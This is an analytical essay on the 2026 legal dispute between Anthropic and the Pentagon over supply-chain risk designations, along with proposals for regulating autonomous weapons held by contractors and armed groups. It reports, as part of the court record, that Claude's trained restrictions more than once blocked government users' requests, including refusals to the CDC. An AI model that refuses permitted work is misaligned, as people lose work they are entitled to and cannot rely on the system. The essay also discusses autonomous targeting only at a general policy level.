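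Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

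On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, when Claude was still part of Maven.

The government later described the ban more narrowly in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

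### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Hegseth's formal letters, dated 3 March, relied on two laws with different definitions. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
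| Scope | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology across the federal government |
| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2-1, 25 September |

Judge Lin had already suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March, as Anthropic notes in a court brief (2026). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair hearing and misapplied the statute. She rejected only the claim that the president had exceeded his powers and the claims against some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

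Much of her reasoning concerned how Anthropic supplies the model. In a four-page memo that served as the Pentagon's main risk assessment, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government offered no evidence for this in court. It also did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model cannot change and that the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

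Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit appeals court wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. The majority found no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI.

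The two rulings describe the same incidents very differently. Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in it. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in battle, but they show that a supplier's training choices can determine what a government user gets.

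The majority and the dissent also disagreed about whether intent matters. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, by the technology industry association CCIA (2026), quotes the majority's view that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, which requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Courthouse News reports that she called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but it quotes both opinions directly.

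The majority's test, like paragraph 25's, depends on what is possible rather than what anyone intends. But section 4713 is meant to protect a buyer from technology that might not work as ordered. An arms control definition has to account for the danger to people a weapon might be used against, and a model that obeys every order could be more dangerous to them than one with restrictions. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to which private companies should be treated as threats in arms control.

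### The position since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse reported that the court had not decided on the request by 20 November, but expected the judges to accept it. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the California ruling.

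That ruling did not put Claude back into military use, because the section 4713 designation remained in force. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend it, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon replaced Claude. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, in an article carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had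 no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells Maven, so it has a commercial interest in saying this.

### Who should decide what a military model may do

The government's best argument is that democratically accountable officials should set the limits on military AI. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but none of them chose Anthropic's managers. If every supplier set its own limits, an army with ten suppliers would have to follow ten different sets of private rules. Officers might have to work out during an attack whether a program would carry out a lawful order.

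Michael told the court, for example, that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exemption from one of the prohibitions. If his account is right, such a call would have given a private company a say in a particular operation. Anthropic maintains that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concern only broad areas of use. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond those terms.

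Anthropic's best argument is about safety. A manufacturer can refuse to certify a crane for a 50-tonne load because it knows where the crane is likely to fail and hurt people below, without trying to run the building site. Amodei similarly told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing how the models behave, not from second-guessing military expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

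These arguments are largely compatible. A government can decide which military uses are lawful, a company can decline to sell its product for some of them, and the government can then buy elsewhere. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The conflict is much more serious once an army depends on a model, because replacing it takes time, about seven months in the Pentagon's case. Michael himself called relying on one model a mistake. Using several suppliers would protect an army from one company's refusal without the government having to call that company a threat.

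Both positions also offer less protection than they appear to. "All lawful uses" is a weak limit because the Pentagon's directive does not ban any autonomous weapon. Anthropic's prohibition was only a contract term, which the company could not enforce technically. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so it had no better means of checking compliance than a foreign government would have.

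### What other suppliers allow

Other large AI companies have loosened their terms for military users. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits military use, but the company has exempted US national security agencies and their contractors since November 2024.

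OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes, but rule out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's prohibition, this limit depends on the Pentagon's own rules. Since the current directive does not require a person to approve each attack, the clause may prevent very little. A memo attributed to Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater", though OpenAI is a direct competitor of his company.

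The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in place of Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns. One company's refusal therefore cannot work as arms control when its competitors will supply the same capability. It can delay a use and show the public that an expert developer considers the use unsafe. A legal requirement binding on every supplier would be more effective.

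Suppliers also influence whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Just Security warns that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms will win contracts. Anduril, for instance, marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which would put them in the Pentagon's supervised class. Its chief executive's account of how the drones are used, however, would make them semi-autonomous. Reviewers should test what the software can do and examine how soldiers use it, rather than rely on the supplier's description.

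### Supplier, contract operator and independent holder

Whether a company poses a proliferation problem depends on what it does with the system. The table separates three roles that people often group together as "private actors":

| Role | Example | Main existing rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic delivering a fixed model to the Pentagon | The state answers for how its forces use the system; national law and export controls bind the company | No international duty to test or report updates |
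| Contract operator | A company whose staff run armed drones for an army | State responsibility and the Montreux Document | The Document does not mention software that selects targets |
| Independent holder | A militia that builds its own autonomous drone | National criminal law, IHL in armed conflict and counter-terrorism duties | No treaty specifically bars it from possessing the drone |

The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so if American soldiers bombed a school because of an error in a private company's software, the United States would be responsible for the strike. The company's employees could still face prosecution if they knowingly helped commit a war crime.

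Paragraph 25 could cover a supplier's model as one component of a lethal autonomous weapon. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes how Claude could in theory identify a target, decide that it met the conditions for attack and launch a weapon. If Claude were connected to a drone in this way, the two would be "operating together". Claude would not be part of a weapon if it were only summarising documents, and Anthropic would not hold an autonomous weapon just by keeping a copy of the model on its servers.

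The Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the ICRC developed and 17 states endorsed in 2008, sets out how existing law applies to private military and security companies. About 60 states now support it. It creates no new legal obligations, but it lists the "maintenance and operation of weapons systems" among these companies' services. A company whose employees steered armed drones for an army would clearly count as a private military and security company, however it described itself.

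The Document gives separate roles to the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the company's home state. The hiring state is responsible for what the company's staff do if it gives them governmental powers or if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Hiring the company does not by itself make the state responsible. The Document also advises governments to consider whether a service could draw a company's staff into taking a direct part in hostilities, during which civilians lose their protection from attack.

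The Montreux Document was written mainly with guards, trainers and technicians in mind, whose conduct a government could supervise. Software makes it harder to distinguish supplying a weapon from operating it. A company that delivers a target-recognition model for the army to test and install is a supplier. But if its engineers retrain the model each night during a war and send it straight to the drones, they are maintaining a weapon system and probably influencing which targets it selects. A revised Montreux Document should count running target-selection software, or updating it in wartime, as a military service, and advise the hiring state to test each update before use.

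A company that runs a service also has power over individual military operations that a supplier lacks. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. He had this power because his company controlled the network's coverage. Anthropic could not have done the same with a copy of Claude deployed on the Pentagon's own network. The Pentagon's fear of a private veto is therefore more justified for services like Starlink than for such a model.

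The rules on state responsibility cover much less of what independent holders do. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American training, arms and money for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua were not enough to make the United States responsible for the rebels' own violations. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. A government that gave a militia autonomous drones might therefore not be responsible for each attack, though supplying the drones might break other rules.

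### What armed groups have done with drones

Armed groups have used drones in combat for years. In October 2016, an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq when it exploded after they had recovered it. The group later dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters over Mosul. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria, and Russia's defence ministry said they flew to preset coordinates by satellite navigation. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used quadcopters to attack Israel's watchtowers and remote-controlled guns. In July 2024, a long-range drone launched by Yemen's Houthi movement killed a man in Tel Aviv.

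No drone in these cases is known to have selected its own target. The attacks are strong evidence that armed groups can obtain, modify and use drones, but not that they already have autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this as a future risk, warning that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them too. It bases the warning on experience with other weapons and cites no cases.

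The technical barrier is probably low, since the necessary programs are public and a small recognition model is cheap to train. A group willing to kill anyone in a crowded street could use software that a careful army would reject, because the software would only have to detect people, whereas a state's army usually needs a model that distinguishes enemy vehicles from its own.

But a group would still have to connect the program to a flight controller and warhead, and make it work outside a laboratory. It may also have little reason to try, since a piloted quadcopter or a drone flying to preset coordinates is enough for many attacks. Jamming is the most likely reason for a group to change its methods, as it apparently was for Russia with the V2U.

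### Extending resolution 1540

The closest model for keeping autonomous weapons from such groups is Security Council resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004. It binds all UN members, including those that have not joined the relevant treaties. States must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it illegal for such actors to make, possess, transfer or use these weapons, and must also secure related materials and maintain border and export controls.

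The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Under this definition, a militia that opposes the government is a non-state actor, but a licensed weapons maker and a contractor that an army hires to run its drones are not, because both act under a state's authority. A rule on autonomous weapons that used the same definition would avoid treating every company with military customers as a proliferator.

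Resolution 1540's definition of means of delivery already includes unmanned systems specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It therefore covers a drone that a terrorist group builds to spray nerve agent, but not one that carries ordinary explosives and selects its own target.

Other resolutions cover part of that gap. Resolution 1373 of 2001 obliges states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and resolution 2370 of 2017 mentions unmanned aircraft and their components. But not every armed group is a terrorist group, and governments disagree about which ones are. These resolutions also focus on supply, while the 1540 model requires each state to outlaw possession and secure the items within its territory.

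An extension could require states to outlaw the making, possession, transfer or use of an autonomous weapon by anyone acting without state authority. With paragraph 25 as the definition of the weapon, it would give these results:

| Holder and system | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Licensed company building autonomous drones for an army | No, because it acts under state authority |
| Contractor operating those drones on the army's orders | No, but the state would have to supervise it |
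| Militia with a captured V2U that works without a modem | Yes, if its software can select and attack targets |
| Militia dropping grenades from a piloted quadcopter | No, because a person selects the target |
| Militia with a drone, a warhead and a recognition program it has not connected | Unclear, because the parts cannot yet attack together |
| Hobbyist whose camera drone follows its owner | No, because it is unarmed |

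The fourth row describes most of what armed groups do with drones now, so the extension would guard against a future problem. The fifth row describes a serious weakness, because police may have to act before anyone combines the parts. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw attempts to obtain the weapons it covers. A similar provision would let a prosecutor use evidence such as messages about a planned attack, without making it an offence to own an ordinary recognition program.

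Software would be much harder to secure than nuclear material, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. States could still require armies and manufacturers to lock up finished weapons, encrypt target-selection software and report thefts. They could do little about models that anyone can already download, so the extension should cover complete weapons and the software made to select targets for them, and leave general-purpose models to other rules.

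The 1540 model has a large political advantage over a ban because states could keep their own autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States, which oppose binding limits on themselves, might accept a rule against terrorists, but any permanent member of the Security Council could veto the resolution. Some governments objected in 2004 that a council of 15 was making law for everyone else. They could object more strongly now, since most states have renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by treaty but no comparable treaty limits autonomous ones. A resolution limited to armed groups could also make states' own possession look more acceptable while the Geneva talks continue.

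States that arm militias abroad would be the hardest to constrain. The Houthis have received drone technology from Iran despite a UN arms embargo, so new wording alone probably would not stop a similar transfer of autonomous drones. The extension would be more useful against theft, commercial sales and home-made weapons, where governments generally want the law to work.

### Is private capability itself a threat?

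In *The Algorithm and the Alliance*, Dhar argues that AI has ended the state's monopoly on large-scale disruption. He says that open-source models now do what once took government resources, and that non-state actors can work at speeds and scales once possible only for states. He wants governments to impose real obligations on private infrastructure. On this view, a capable company or group is a proliferation concern even before it attacks anyone.

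His examples do not prove the claim about non-state actors. The drone swarms he mentions were in Ukraine, where two states are fighting, and the United States attributes the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone networks to hackers linked to the Chinese state. The evidence from Mosul and Gaza supports the claim better, though it concerns piloted drones. He is more convincing on companies, because governments now depend on private networks and models that few of them could replace quickly.

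The opposing view is that state responsibility is enough. Governments license weapons makers, sign the contracts and give the orders, so other states can hold them to account without creating a new category of private proliferator. State responsibility works fairly well for suppliers, and it also keeps an army from blaming a mistaken strike on a vendor's program. It fails for armed groups that no state controls, and it works for contract operators only if the hiring state supervises them and keeps records. Otherwise, nobody may be able to show whose instructions the operators followed.

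Possessing a powerful general model is too broad a test for a threat, because a hospital with a copy of Llama would meet it. A better definition would depend on who can make a weapon select and attack targets, and whether they act under a state's lawful authority. Anthropic had no such control over a deployed copy of Claude. A company would have such control if it could change the targeting software of another country's drones overnight, even if it had sold every drone and employed no soldiers.
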